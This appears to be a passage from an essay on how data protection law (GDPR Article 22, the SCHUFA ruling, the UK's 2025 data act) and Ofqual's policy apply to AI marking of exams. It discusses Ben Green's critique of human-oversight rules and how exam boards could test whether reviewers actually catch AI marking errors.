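The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to exams. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The case concerned Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

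A mark that decides whether someone gets into university could well be significant enough to fall under Article 22, but a mark on a practice quiz wouldn't be. Adding a person to the process takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that person's involvement is real. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A lecturer who clicks "approve" without reading the essay doesn't meet that standard.

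In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws "strongly" on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA said that the lender had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the woman might have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

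Exam scoring can involve the same division of work. Suppose a company's AI scores an English test and a university rejects every applicant with a score below 100. The university makes the formal decision, but the score determines it, so the SCHUFA judgment might make the company responsible under Article 22. A similar argument could apply to a university that almost always approves the marks its AI proposes. Both arguments would extend the judgment from predicting whether someone will repay a debt to assessing how good an answer is.

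The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or religion.

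The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and lets the government specify in regulations what counts. This makes it easier for universities to use automated marking, with appeals, under data protection law. Exam boards in England have the same freedom under data protection law but can't use it for regulated qualifications, because Ofqual's ban still applies.

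### Whether oversight has to work

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 critique of rules like these, University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials could override the machine, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

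Green argues that all three assume people can reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they mostly can't do. He thinks the rules can therefore do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. A university would be doing the same if it answered complaints about its marking software by saying that a lecturer approves every mark.

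The rules in this section differ in what they require of people, but have similar gaps when it comes to evidence.

| Rule | What the person must do | What it asks about whether this improves marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's 2024 policy | Exercise judgement in deciding the mark | Asks for evidence about AI as a sole marker, not about people who review AI marks |
| Academic judgment in universities | Form an expert opinion | Nothing, since the adjudicator can't review the opinion |
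| EU AI Act | Be able to understand, question and override the AI | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence over the decision, or intervene on request | Nothing specific |
| UK data law since 2026 | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene on request | Nothing specific |

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead. For an exam board, the evidence could come from a trial in which examiners reviewed AI marks with planted errors. If they caught 20% of the errors and spoiled 5% of the correct marks, their review would add more errors than it removed for an engine that was wrong 10% of the time, so the board couldn't offer it as a safeguard.

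Green's critique was about government algorithms in general, and the evidence on marking is more mixed. In the Chinese study by Xiao and colleagues, the experienced teachers ended up slightly more accurate than the AI, though there were only five of them. The evidence supports testing reviewers before relying on them, as Green proposes, but not assuming that they will fail.

### What regulators can say in reply

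An exam system needs more than accuracy. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that even technically perfect marking would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible when it went wrong. He also says that students must be able to challenge their marks, which is harder if nobody can explain them. A trial that counts how many errors reviewers catch doesn't measure whether students can get an explanation or will trust the result.

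Bauckham has told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). One difficulty is that reviewers of GCSE and A-level marks can change a mark only if it wasn't a reasonable one for the answer, not just because they would have given a different one. When an examiner gave the mark, the reviewer can consider how that person applied the mark scheme. If an AI gave it, the reviewer could still check the mark against the mark scheme but might not be able to find out what went wrong, or whether the same fault had affected thousands of other scripts.

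That is a serious problem, but having an examiner glance at and approve each mark wouldn't solve it. A board could do more for students by guaranteeing that an examiner will mark any challenged script from scratch and by searching for similar errors whenever an appeal succeeds.

Bauckham is also concerned about bias, and cites a study in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. To detect a small bias of this kind, the board has to compare marks across many students, because an examiner who reads one script at a time is unlikely to notice it.

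Green's main criticism doesn't apply to Ofqual's ban in the way it applies to rules like Article 14. The AI Act allows a school to use a high-risk scoring system if it meets requirements that include human oversight, so ineffective oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. As long as examiners in England mark scripts themselves, the ban doesn't lend credibility to any AI. That would change if a board had AI propose every mark for examiners to approve. Ofqual would then have to decide whether approval counts as human judgement, and it would have little basis for saying yes without knowing how often the examiners caught a wrong mark.
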